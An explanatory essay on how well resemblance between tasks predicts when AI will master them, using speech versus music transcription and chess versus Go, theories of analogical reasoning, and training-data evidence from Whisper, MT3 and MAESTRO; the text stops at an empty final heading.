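# How well resemblance between tasks predicts when AI will master them

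## What it means to forecast a capability from a similar task

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from one task to another. They might argue that software should soon turn recorded music into a score because it already turns speech into text, or that computers must soon master Go because they beat the best chess players. Such a *task analogy* predicts that AI will master one task, the *target task*, because that task resembles another that AI already performs, the *source task*. Task analogies are easy to make, since almost any two tasks resemble each other in some way, but it is hard to tell which resemblances matter.

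The music example is a real forecast from Manifold's *Will human-level automated (AI or otherwise) music transcription exist in 2024?*, a prediction market where users bet play money on the answer. One trader wondered whether anybody was working on such a system. The market's creator didn't know of anyone, but thought music transcription was "a similar problem to voice-to-text" and guessed that anyone who tried would "quickly have some reasonable amount of success".

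The short comment contains most of what a task analogy needs. The source task is speech recognition, and the target task is writing down the notes of a recording. The creator did not list the *shared features*, but the obvious ones are that both tasks start from audio and end in a string of symbols that a trained person could also write. Something also has to *carry over* from the source task, or the resemblance would be a coincidence. Here it seems to be the technique, since the creator thought the only thing missing was someone to apply it.

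The remaining parts of a forecast are a *standard of success* and a *date*, and the comment and the market differ on both. The commenter predicted reasonable success soon after somebody tried. The market required roughly the accuracy of a trained human during 2024, on a fairly complex metal song with no published score that the market's creator could find. The creator thought a good musician could transcribe the song well enough to record a cover with no noticeable difference in the notes. The market resolved NO, but that doesn't show whether the commenter's vaguer prediction was wrong.

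### Feasibility, method and date

Another trader in the same market thought the technology was within reach but that "someone should still actually build it". This remark distinguishes two claims that forecasters often conflate: that a task is feasible, and that a system will do it by a given date. The *arrival* of a capability, here and below, is the date when a system first meets a stated standard. Many task analogies add a third claim, that the method that worked on the source task will also work on the target task. Each of these claims can be right while the others are wrong.

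Feng-Hsiung Hsu helped build Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Ten years later, the best Go programs still could not beat good human players. Yet in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu said he believed engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion level within another ten years using brute force, the method that had worked for chess. A brute-force program examines every legal move, every reply and so on to a certain depth, scores the resulting positions with a fairly crude formula, and picks the move that leads to the best outcome.

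AI mastered Go within the ten years. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. But AlphaGo used a different method from Deep Blue, rather than a larger version of the same one. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, described a search steered by two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers set by training. One network proposes promising moves and the other estimates who is winning. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

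Hsu was right about feasibility and the date but wrong about the method. Some of the chess method did survive, because AlphaGo still looked ahead. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a reply to Hsu, had doubted the chess method and called Monte Carlo search the most promising direction. In that technique, which AlphaGo used, the program plays many games out to the end and learns from the results. Judged by its date alone, Hsu's forecast would count as a success for the chess analogy, although the brute force that Hsu expected to carry over mostly did not.

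In Hsu's day, engineers built each method for one game. The leading systems of 2026 share much more of their methods. *Pretraining* means training a model on a large body of general data, such as text from the web, before adapting it to particular tasks. *Reinforcement learning* means scoring a model's attempts at a task and training it to favour whatever scored well, without needing labelled examples of the right answer.

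In AlphaGo, the reward came from winning games. Its move-proposing network first studied 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict the human's choice 57% of the time. Silver and Hassabis explained that it then improved by playing games between versions of itself. The rules of Go make it possible to determine who won with almost no effort. A *verifier* for a task is a procedure that easily and reliably checks whether an output is correct.

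OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of one of the leading models of 2026, credits years of work on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and lists web browsing, software engineering and science among the model's strengths. When one method works for so many tasks, the claim that it will also work for a similar task is much safer than it was for Hsu. The forecast then depends more on whether the target task has comparable training data and a usable verifier.

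### Resemblance as an argument for delay

A forecaster can also use resemblance pessimistically, by making a *shared-difficulty argument* that the target task needs the same missing abilities as another unsolved task, so AI cannot master the target task first. In the extreme case, researchers informally call a task "AI-complete" if they think solving it would take general intelligence. The term is borrowed from the "NP-complete" problems of computer science, where a fast solution to any one would yield a fast solution to all.

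In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather discuss poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, considered this thoroughly disproved even before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The machine could already beat almost anyone, yet it could not have answered whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about the deeper ability to step outside a game and reason about it. He credited that ability for Kasparov's win in his first match against Deep Blue, though Deep Blue won the rematch without it.

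After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people made the same argument about Go. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published less than three months after the match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute force worthless for the game and said a program would have to "play smart like a person". The article presented a future win over a human champion as a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing, and a program achieved such a win less than nineteen years later.

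Fotland was roughly right about the difficulty. Strong Go does seem to require a sense of patterns that search cannot replace without a great deal of computation, and AlphaGo's networks supplied one. He was wrong that such a sense would arrive only together with much of the rest of human intelligence. A task analogy needs only one workable route to the target task, but a shared-difficulty argument has to rule out every route that bypasses the missing ability, including routes nobody has thought of yet, which is hard to do decades in advance.

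### What counts as solved

Optimists and pessimists both rely on the word "solved", which often means only a high score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. For speech recognition, the usual rule is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Systems now routinely score below 5% on curated test sets, and researchers have been announcing human parity since 2016.

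In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven widely used speech recognition systems on harder recordings to see whether the problem was solved. In English, the average error rate on undegraded recordings was 4.1% for sentences read aloud and 19.9% for ordinary conversation. Inserting short gaps of noise between fragments of speech raised the error rate to only 6.7% for the read sentences, but to 87.6% for conversation. A forecaster who starts from the claim that speech recognition is solved should say which of these results the claim refers to.

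A high test score can overstate a model's ability. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) examined a popular test set of European Parliament speeches whose reference transcripts contain mistakes affecting roughly 3% of the words. Software that wrote down exactly what the speakers said would lose marks for those words. The highest-scoring open models tended to reproduce the mistakes instead, and sometimes filled in numbers that the researchers had silenced in the audio. These models had apparently learned patterns specific to the test as well as how to transcribe speech.

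Surveys of experts use a different standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. It defined feasible as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the task in under a year if it chose to, and respondents were to ignore whether any would. This removes commercial interest from the question, which helps with a niche task like music transcription, which the Manifold traders were unsure would be profitable. It also makes the answers harder to check, because if no laboratory tries a task, there is no evidence of whether one could have done it.

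The survey's task descriptions can be stricter than their short names suggest. The speech recognition task required transcribing varied accents in a noisy environment as well as a typical human. The Go task required defeating the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Grace and colleagues estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million against itself. AlphaGo therefore fell far short of the survey's version of the task, even though computers had mastered Go in the everyday sense by 2016. Wording also matters in the survey's broadest forecasts. It gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds of the full automation of every occupation until 2116.

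Dependable use is a stricter standard than a successful demonstration. A demonstration may need only one success in several attempts, but a bank's telephone service has to work consistently. Suppose a system completes a task with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, pass@k is almost 1, while pass^k is about 0.35.

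*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports a gap between capability and reliability in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Newer models were more capable than older ones, but their reliability was only moderately higher on a customer service test and barely higher on a set of general-assistant questions.

Some errors also matter far more than others. *Voice Agents* (2026) notes that one wrong name or number can change what a voice assistant does, even if it transcribed everything else correctly. In *AI transcription on MusicRadar*, Hein tried a music transcription program that got pitches and durations right but placed every note an eighth note late, and judged the output "totally worthless for actual use". The program would have scored nearly full marks on a benchmark that counted only pitches and durations.

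### Analogy, trend and calculation

Grace and colleagues list several other tools for forecasters, but concede that nobody has an established method for making such judgements well. Outside AI, forecasters have used analogy in a more disciplined way. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, had experts list past cases, rate how similar each was to the case at hand, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new one. An administrator then derived the forecast. Across eight conflict situations, these forecasts were right 46% of the time, while unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. The structured forecasts were right 60% of the time when the experts could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest. What people decide in a dispute is very different from what software can learn, so these percentages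 are little evidence about AI, but they are some reason to write the comparison out instead of trusting the first likeness that comes to mind.

Extending a trend differs from forecasting from a similar task because it uses results from a single task and assumes only that the trend will continue. For example, measurements of brute-force chess programs showed that searching one *ply* (one move by one player) deeper added 200 to 300 rating points. In an IEEE Spectrum article, Hsu wondered whether this nearly linear trend would continue to world-champion level, about 2900 points. Deeper search did keep helping, though part of the eventual gain came from better scoring of positions and a more selective search.

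One can also estimate a task's difficulty by working out what it requires, as Hsu did for Go. A player has around 200 legal moves at each turn, so looking 12 plies ahead without shortcuts means examining about 200¹², or 4 × 10²⁷, positions. Pruning, which discards branches that cannot affect the choice of move, seemed able to cut the effective number of options per turn to about its fourth root, leaving about 200³, or 8 million, positions. Most of the computation would go into scoring the positions at the end of each branch. A program cannot count territory until it has worked out which stones will survive, and Hsu thought this might require searching between a thousand and a million further positions each time.

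At the top of that range, the machine would have to run a million times faster than Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second. Hsu reached that factor by combining three hardware improvements, each contributing a factor of 100: newer chips, running 480 of them in parallel, and ten more years of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

The last step of Hsu's estimate relies on the chess analogy again. A search as deep as Deep Blue's would beat the best Go players only if they calculate about as deeply as the best chess players do. Hsu stated this as an assumption, and nothing in the arithmetic supports it.

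## When a resemblance between tasks supports a prediction

Every prediction based on a task analogy depends on an assumption, as Hsu's did on one about how deeply Go players calculate. Two tasks can be alike in many ways that don't affect whether AI will master both, so the forecaster has to know or guess which similarities matter.

### Why counting shared features does not work

Counting the features that two tasks share can help judge an analogy between them only if someone decides beforehand which features to include. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that, without such a choice, every pair of things shares the same number of features.

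If we have no view about which features are important, we have to treat every possible group of tasks as a feature that its members have and other tasks lack. Three tasks, such as transcribing speech, transcribing music and folding laundry, form eight groups, including the empty group and the group of all three. Speech and music transcription both belong to two of these groups (the one with just those two and the one with all three) and are both missing from two others (the empty group and laundry on its own), so they agree on four of the eight features. Speech transcription and laundry folding also agree on four, as do music transcription and laundry folding. With n tasks there are 2ⁿ groups, and any two tasks agree on exactly half of them. Watanabe's result is called the "ugly duckling theorem" because, on this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

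Few people would call "being either speech transcription or laundry folding" a real feature, but excluding it requires a view about which features matter, and the count does not provide one. Speech and music transcription look alike to someone who gives weight to sound and symbols, but might look quite different to someone who cares mostly about the supply of training examples. A forecaster can set these weights by judgement or fit a model that learns them from past results.

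Counting shared features has problems even when the list of features is sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* discusses John Stuart Mill's rule that if two things agree on nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they agree on a further one is 0.9. The ratio depends on how finely one divides the properties, since "starts from a recording" could count as one feature or as several. The known properties are also far from a random sample, because someone arguing for an analogy will list similarities and a critic will list differences.

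In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but none of them explains why Earth has life.

### Sorting the features

The philosopher Mary Hesse suggested setting out an analogy as a table with one column for each side. Using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes, the known similarities form the *positive analogy* and the known differences the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The Manifold trader's comparison might look like this:

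| Speech recognition | Music transcription | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a recording | Starts from a recording | Positive |
| Ends in a string of symbols | Ends in a string of symbols | Positive |
| Usually one voice at a time | Often several instruments at once | Negative |
| Many recordings with matching transcripts | Enough recordings with matching scores? | Neutral |

Hesse distinguished these horizontal comparisons from the vertical relations within each column, which connect a task's features to one another. She considered an analogy acceptable only if the shared features are causally related to the predicted feature in the source. She also required that some of the similarities be observable and that the target not be known to lack any essential property of the source.

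The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these conditions rule out some good arguments. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its crooked path. Because pointed metal attracted electricity, he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal. Which differences count as essential also depends on the argument's conclusion.

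Paul Bartha, another philosopher, proposed a looser test that starts with the vertical relations. The person making the argument states what connects the known features to success in the source, then checks whether the target is known to lack any feature this connection relies on. Speech recognisers learn from many hours of recordings matched with transcripts, so the matched examples are critical. Having several instruments is critical only if the method relies on hearing one voice at a time.

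The music analogy would pass Bartha's test as long as nobody has shown that the matched scores are lacking. But in Bartha's account, passing establishes only that a prediction deserves investigation, not that it has any particular probability. That is enough to justify trying to build a music transcriber, but not enough to justify betting that one will exist by the end of 2024.

### Surface and relational likeness

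In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) separated useful resemblances from idle ones differently, by distinguishing attributes, which belong to a single object, from relations, which hold between objects. A good analogy depends on shared relations. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, and it doesn't matter whether both are cylindrical. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

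Gentner also argued that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a system of causes. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets but not the fact that it is hotter, because mass helps explain which body orbits which.

Speech recognition and music transcription have a surface likeness because both start from a sound file. They also have a relational likeness in how a system can learn them. In speech recognition, a training procedure compares the system's output with a human transcript and adjusts the system to reduce the mismatch. Many such adjustments make the system accurate. The same causal process could work for music, with scores in place of transcripts. It could also work for sorting photographs by subject, which does not involve sound.

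People tend to notice surface resemblances first. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a case by analogy, and the case had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen. 70% of them thought of the film and used it when the case also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. A forecaster asked about music will therefore probably think of speech before a task with a more similar supply of data. Experts are better at recalling cases that match only in structure. Surface resemblance is still some evidence of structural resemblance, since the two often occur together in ordinary life.

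A close structural match can mislead too. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago is a better candidate for life than Mars today, because freezing temperatures make life less likely. Yet by Gentner's principle the analogy should favour life on Mars today, which matches Antarctica more closely. Tasks can share obstacles in the same way. If two tasks both depend on scarce and expensive expert labels, that important causal relation is a reason to expect slow progress on both.

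### Features that fix the outcome

Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), asked what we would have to know for an analogy to be logically valid. Suppose Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang, and the cars have the same design, engine and condition. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's is probably worth about the same. But if John's car is red, it does not follow that Bob's is. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, so the amount of similarity cannot explain why only the first is a good argument.

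The difference is that make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine a car's value but not its colour. Davies and Russell call this kind of background knowledge a *determination rule*. If F stands for the determining features and G for the outcome, the rule in its simplest form says that for all x and y,

F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y).

Any two things that have the same F also have the same G. The rule does not specify the value of G, so one still has to look at John's car to find out what Bob's is worth. Davies and Russell considered this essential, because if the background knowledge included a price list, the conclusion would follow without John's car and no analogy would be needed.

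A determination rule can favour the less similar case. In one example, a program has to infer the native language of Jack, a six-foot British man. It can compare him with Giuseppe, a six-foot Italian man, or Jill, a British woman two inches shorter. Jack has more in common with Giuseppe, but the program has a rule that nationality determines native language, so it relies on Jill's case and infers that Jack speaks English, as she does.

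For AI, F might include the available method, the amount and quality of training data and whether a verifier exists, and G might be whether a system reaches a stated standard. If those features determined the outcome, and music transcription matched speech recognition on all of them, we could validly deduce the outcome for music transcription from the outcome for speech recognition. If the tasks differed on even one feature, we could not use the rule to reason from speech recognition, though music transcription might still be within reach. A sceptic's objection that music is different therefore matters only if the difference belongs in F.

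But forecasters rarely have such a rule. In 1934 a pharmacologist testing meperidine noticed that it made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and it proved an effective painkiller. Nobody could have listed everything that determines whether a drug relieves pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Davies and Russell left open how a system should acquire such rules, but suggested inferring them from examples.

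Davies's *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) introduced "uniformity", a statistical counterpart to determination, for cases where shared features make the same outcome likely without guaranteeing it. Uniformity is closer to what an AI forecaster can hope to find. Even a rough list of determining factors is useful, and experts can often name the factors behind an outcome long before they can explain how they combine.

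### When a task needs every input

The forecast depends heavily on how the factors combine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that somebody thinks the arrival of human-level music transcription by a certain date depends on three things: the method used for speech has to carry over (probability 0.8), enough training data has to appear in time (0.3), and developers have to be able to measure success (0.9).

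A forecaster who judges by overall similarity does something like averaging them, which gives 0.67 and makes arrival look likely. But if the task needs all three inputs, and they are independent, the probability is

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22.

An average allows a strong input to make up for a weak one, but a method that learns from matched scores is of little use if nobody has collected any. The average also doesn't show which input deserves attention, because adding 0.1 to any of the three raises it by 0.03. In the product, adding 0.1 to the data input raises the result to 0.29, while adding it to measurement raises the result only to 0.24.

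The inputs are probably not independent, since a promising method attracts money, and money pays for data. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of the first input by the probability of the second given the first, and then by the probability of the third given both. If enough data appears only when the method works, the probability of data given a working method is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and the overall probability rises to 0.27. However correlated the inputs are, the overall probability cannot exceed 0.3, because all three cannot occur together more often than the rarest one occurs. It could be as low as zero if enough data appeared only when one of the other inputs failed.

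Substitutes can matter much more than correlation. If developers could train on artificial recordings generated from existing scores, and this had an even chance of working when there wasn't enough real data, the probability of meeting the data requirement would rise from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The forecast would more than double, to 0.47. If any one of the three original inputs were enough by itself, the forecast would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1, or almost 0.99.

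Multiplying the probabilities of separate requirements can make a forecast too pessimistic. Ten requirements with a probability of 0.9 each give a combined probability of only 0.35, and splitting them further lowers it unless the forecaster raises the individual probabilities. Fotland's forecast about Go was too pessimistic because it assumed that a program would have to play like a person.

Left to themselves, people seem to err in the other direction. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) cites research in which people judging outcomes that require several stages treated their best guesses about the early stages as certainties. In the music example, this would mean rounding 0.8 and 0.9 up to 1 and arriving at 0.3 instead of 0.22.

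### An experiment with structured analogies

This logic does not show that people forecast better when they compare cases carefully. Green and Armstrong designed their structured procedure because they suspected that people usually stop looking once they find an analogy that supports what they already think. In one of their examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, by analogy with the Welsh port of Milford Haven, which it considered the most comparable site. But Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. A forecaster who reasons from a source task that AI has mastered only on a benchmark runs a similar risk.

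They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a stand-off between two countries over a dam. They disguised the details where necessary and discarded answers from anyone who recognised a case. Each conflict came with three to six possible outcomes, so guessing at random would be right 28% of the time on average.

Some of the experts picked an outcome, while others listed past cases and rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10. The researchers then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, whatever the expert believed.

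| Forecasts | Correct | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% | – |
| Unaided experts | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% | 97 |
| One analogy only | 38% | 53 |
| Two or more analogies | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. The gain was large for the dam dispute (92% against 50%), but the unaided experts were more accurate in the nurses' dispute (73% against 57%). General expertise made little difference. In the companion paper, students with no special knowledge were right 29% of the time, nearly as often as the unaided experts.

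The mechanical rule was also more accurate than the experts' own conclusions. Experts who made their own predictions after completing the exercise were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where they contradicted their own analogies, they were right only 25% of the time, while the rule was right 45% of the time. The researchers also tried four ways of pooling all the analogies for a conflict, but these were right only 39% or 40% of the time, so the case an expert rated as closest was apparently a better guide than the pooled analogies.

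The researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random, which weakens the comparison. Of the 106 unaided forecasts, 44 came from experts who were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any, so the structured group contained only people who knew of a relevant case. Counting those 44 forecasts in the structured group would lower its accuracy to roughly 42%, still clearly above the accuracy of about 31% among experts who were never asked for analogies. The 60% figure is less reliable because it rests on 23 forecasts, and experts who can recall two similar conflicts, one of them from direct experience, may understand such conflicts better.

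The experiment offers some support for using a rule to make technology forecasts once the cases have scores. But the experts chose from a short list of outcomes that did not specify when anything would happen. A forecast about AI usually has to include a date, and the methods available can change completely between the source task and the target task.

Green and Armstrong repeat an anecdote that comes closer to forecasting a date. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team designing a school curriculum in Israel that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The comparable projects helped a great deal here, but they involved people doing familiar work that didn't depend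 on a new invention.

### Who picks the cases

Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to public concern about global warming. They collected 26 earlier cases in which experts had endorsed alarming forecasts about the effects of human activity, and coded whether each forecast had proved accurate and whether government action had helped. Gelman liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed" (*An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, 2013).

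Gelman, a statistician, knew two of the cases well: cancer from electrical wiring and lung cancer from radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. He doubted that either was comparable to global warming. Both risks were limited (at most several thousand cancers a year in the United States for radon), whereas the feared effects of climate change include the flooding of whole regions. He said small risks might still be informative about large ones if the forecaster made the extrapolation an explicit part of the model.

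Gelman also disputed how Green and Armstrong had coded the forecasts. They marked the radon forecast as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon in the home saves lives. They marked the wiring forecast the same way, though Gelman understood the consensus to be that wiring has no effect on cancer.

One of Gelman's readers, who taught forecasting, thought that the choice of analogies could itself be a source of bias. Another noticed that none of the 26 forecasts was coded as "accurate". If every alarm in a collection was false or exaggerated, any new alarm will look false too, however carefully the forecaster applies the rule. A list of AI tasks would be similarly biased if it included only tasks that AI mastered soon after a similar one. Green and Armstrong's written procedure had called for experts with different viewpoints to nominate cases and for fixed criteria to screen them. A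 forecaster who adopts those safeguards should still check that the final list contains both successes and failures.

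## Training data: speech recognition and music transcription

The table comparing speech recognition with music transcription left open whether there were enough recordings with matching scores. Researchers had answered that question years before the Manifold market tested the analogy. In *Automatic Music Transcription* (2019), Benetos, Dixon and colleagues explained that labelling every note in a recording takes a great deal of time and expertise, and that the lack of such labels had limited powerful learning methods to special cases such as solo piano. So the analogy already failed Bartha's test in 2019, because music transcription lacked the labelled data that success in speech recognition depended on.

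### What the two tasks share

Like the market's creator, Benetos and colleagues compare the two tasks. They say that people in the field widely regard music transcription as the musical equivalent of speech recognition. They note that both tasks turn sound into symbols and benefit from a model of which sequences are likely. A speech recogniser can use context to choose between "ice cream" and "I scream", and a music system that has detected the chords C major, G major and A minor can treat F major as a likely next chord.

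This second likeness mattered much less for music. Models of likely word sequences had drastically improved speech recognition, but as of 2019 nobody had shown the same effect in music. One team trained a network to predict the next notes in a piece, using a large collection of files in MIDI, the standard computer format for notes. The network did only modestly better than a much simpler statistical model.

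The tasks also differ in how sounds overlap. A speech recogniser usually follows one voice at a time, while the 88 keys of a piano allow 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, combinations of notes at any instant. Notes that sound good together are especially hard to separate. Each note has a *fundamental* frequency and *harmonics* at two, three, four times that frequency and so on. In a C major chord, the fundamentals of C, E and G are in the ratio 4:5:6, so in the same units the frequencies are:

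- C: 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, …
- E: 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, …
- G: 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, …

Every fifth frequency of C (20, 40, 60 and so on) is also a frequency of E, and every third (12, 24, 36 and so on) is also a frequency of G. Every fifteenth belongs to both, and we subtract those once to avoid counting them twice. The share of C's frequencies that coincide with another note is therefore

1/5 + 1/3 − 1/15 = 7/15 ≈ 46.7%.

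The same calculation gives 33.3% for E and 60% for G. Software can measure the total energy at a shared frequency but cannot easily determine how much came from each note.

Musicians playing together tune to each other and start notes at the same time, unlike two people talking at once, whose sounds also overlap. Many methods of separating sounds assume that the sources are statistically independent, so they are less reliable for music.

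Music transcription might therefore have lagged behind speech because the sound is harder to untangle, because labelled examples are scarcer, or for both reasons.

### How much labelled audio each task had

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts. Roughly 438,000 of those hours paired English speech with English text. Much of the work was filtering the data, for example to remove transcripts written by other speech recognisers, which often lacked commas or were entirely in capitals. The model was a standard Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. On 25 English recordings, Whisper's error rate was only a fraction of a percentage point higher than that of professional human transcribers.

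The researchers trained a medium-sized version of Whisper on fractions of its training data to find out how much the quantity mattered. The hours in this table cover all languages.

| Hours of training audio | Word error rate, English | Word error rate, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

They also compared languages within the full model. The error rate roughly halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training data, so a language with 240 hours of transcribed speech would have about four times the error rate of one with 60,000 hours. The amount of training data was a very good predictor here, explaining 83% of the variation in error rates between languages (with both on a logarithmic scale).

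The amount of training data was a much worse predictor for translation into English, where it explained only 24% of the variation. Welsh seemed to have 9,000 hours of translation data, yet the model translated it badly. Most of the "Welsh" was English audio with English captions, which the language detector had misclassified. A forecaster who counts labelled hours should also check whether the labels are correct.

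Music transcription had far less data. For *MT3*, Gardner, Simon and colleagues (2021) assembled the largest public collection then known for training a model on many kinds of music transcription. It held about 237 hours of real recordings and 1,512 hours of synthetic audio generated by software from MIDI files. Some of the synthetic audio is counted twice because one dataset remixes another. Of the real recordings, 199 hours were solo piano and 3 were solo guitar, leaving about 35 hours that could contain several instruments. The smallest Whisper experiment used nearly a hundred times as much audio as those 35 hours and got almost a third of English words wrong.

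The web has plenty of sheet music, but a score doesn't show when each note sounds in a particular recording. Performers depart from the score, and it can be hard to tell which of many published versions they played. People caption speech because viewers want subtitles, but nobody needs a precise log of every note a band plays, just as few people keep records of the motor commands behind a robot's movements.

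MT3 used a method from language processing almost unchanged. It used a standard Transformer to transcribe a piece as a series of symbols for times, instruments and pitches. The researchers chose a small model because larger ones were more prone to overfitting, or learning quirks of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Overfitting is a common sign of too little data.

Researchers usually grade transcriptions by their *F1 score*, which combines precision P (the share of the notes written down that are correct) with recall R (the share of the true notes that were found):

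F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Gardner and colleagues trained the music transcription model MT3 on each of six datasets separately, then on all six together. For a set of chamber pieces with only about an hour of audio, the F1 score for getting a note's pitch, start and end right rose from 16 to 58 out of 100 with the combined training. The test pieces and the type of model were the same, so the additional data must have caused the improvement.

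But the scores depended on more than hours of data. Training on 3 hours of solo guitar gave a score of 65, while training on 34 hours of classical recordings with up to eight instruments gave only 21. Part of this gap probably comes from the labels, which were precise in the guitar set but poorly aligned with the audio in the classical set.

### Solo piano as a partial control

Solo piano helps separate the two explanations, because its harmonics overlap but labels are plentiful. The Yamaha Disklavier is an acoustic grand piano that records which keys the pianist presses, when and how hard. Hawthorne, Stasyuk and colleagues (2018), in *Enabling Factorized Piano Music Modeling and Generation with the MAESTRO Dataset*, obtained these records from nine years of a piano competition. The records were so precise that judges could assess auditions remotely by listening to another Disklavier replay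 them.

The resulting dataset, MAESTRO, had 172 hours of music, about ten times as much as earlier piano datasets, with labels accurate to about 3 milliseconds. A model trained on it scored 95.3 for pitch and start time on pieces outside its training data. Three years later, MT3 scored 95 by the same measure on piano but only 50 on the classical ensemble recordings. Piano notes also overlap, so overlap alone evidently does not prevent accurate transcription.

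Much of the improvement in piano transcription came from better methods, though. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Robust Automatic Piano Transcription* (Edwards, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new network design had already raised scores on MAPS, an older piano test, by more than 50%, and that MAESTRO added only another 5%. That gain depended on adding small changes in pitch, echo and noise to the recordings. Without them, Hawthorne and colleagues' model scored 83.0 on MAPS, barely above the previous model's 82.3.

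MAESTRO was less useful than its number of hours suggests because its recordings sounded alike. Edwards and colleagues replayed the entire dataset on a Disklavier in a studio, which gave them the same notes on a different piano in a different room. A model trained only on the studio version scored 97.3 on studio recordings of the test pieces but 80.8 on the original recordings. Training on the original, the studio version and six synthetic pianos, again with artificial variations, raised the score on MAPS from 82.4 to 88.4 with the same network design and no new music. As a forecasting feature, *data supply* therefore has to include variety as well as hours.

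Speech recognition models also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of recordings when their labelled data was narrower. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a model trained to transcribe LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of audiobooks. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's test. On other recordings, Whisper's average error rate was 12.8%, compared with 29.3% for the other model.

Piano is only a partial control because it is a single instrument, and one that is convenient to transcribe because its pitches are fixed and each note starts with a clear strike. The guitar result also suggests that a single instrument needs much less data. High piano scores may not carry over to unfamiliar recordings, and *Sound and Music Biases in Deep Music Transcription Models* (2025) still called this kind of robustness "underexplored".

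### The 2024 market and the 2025 challenge

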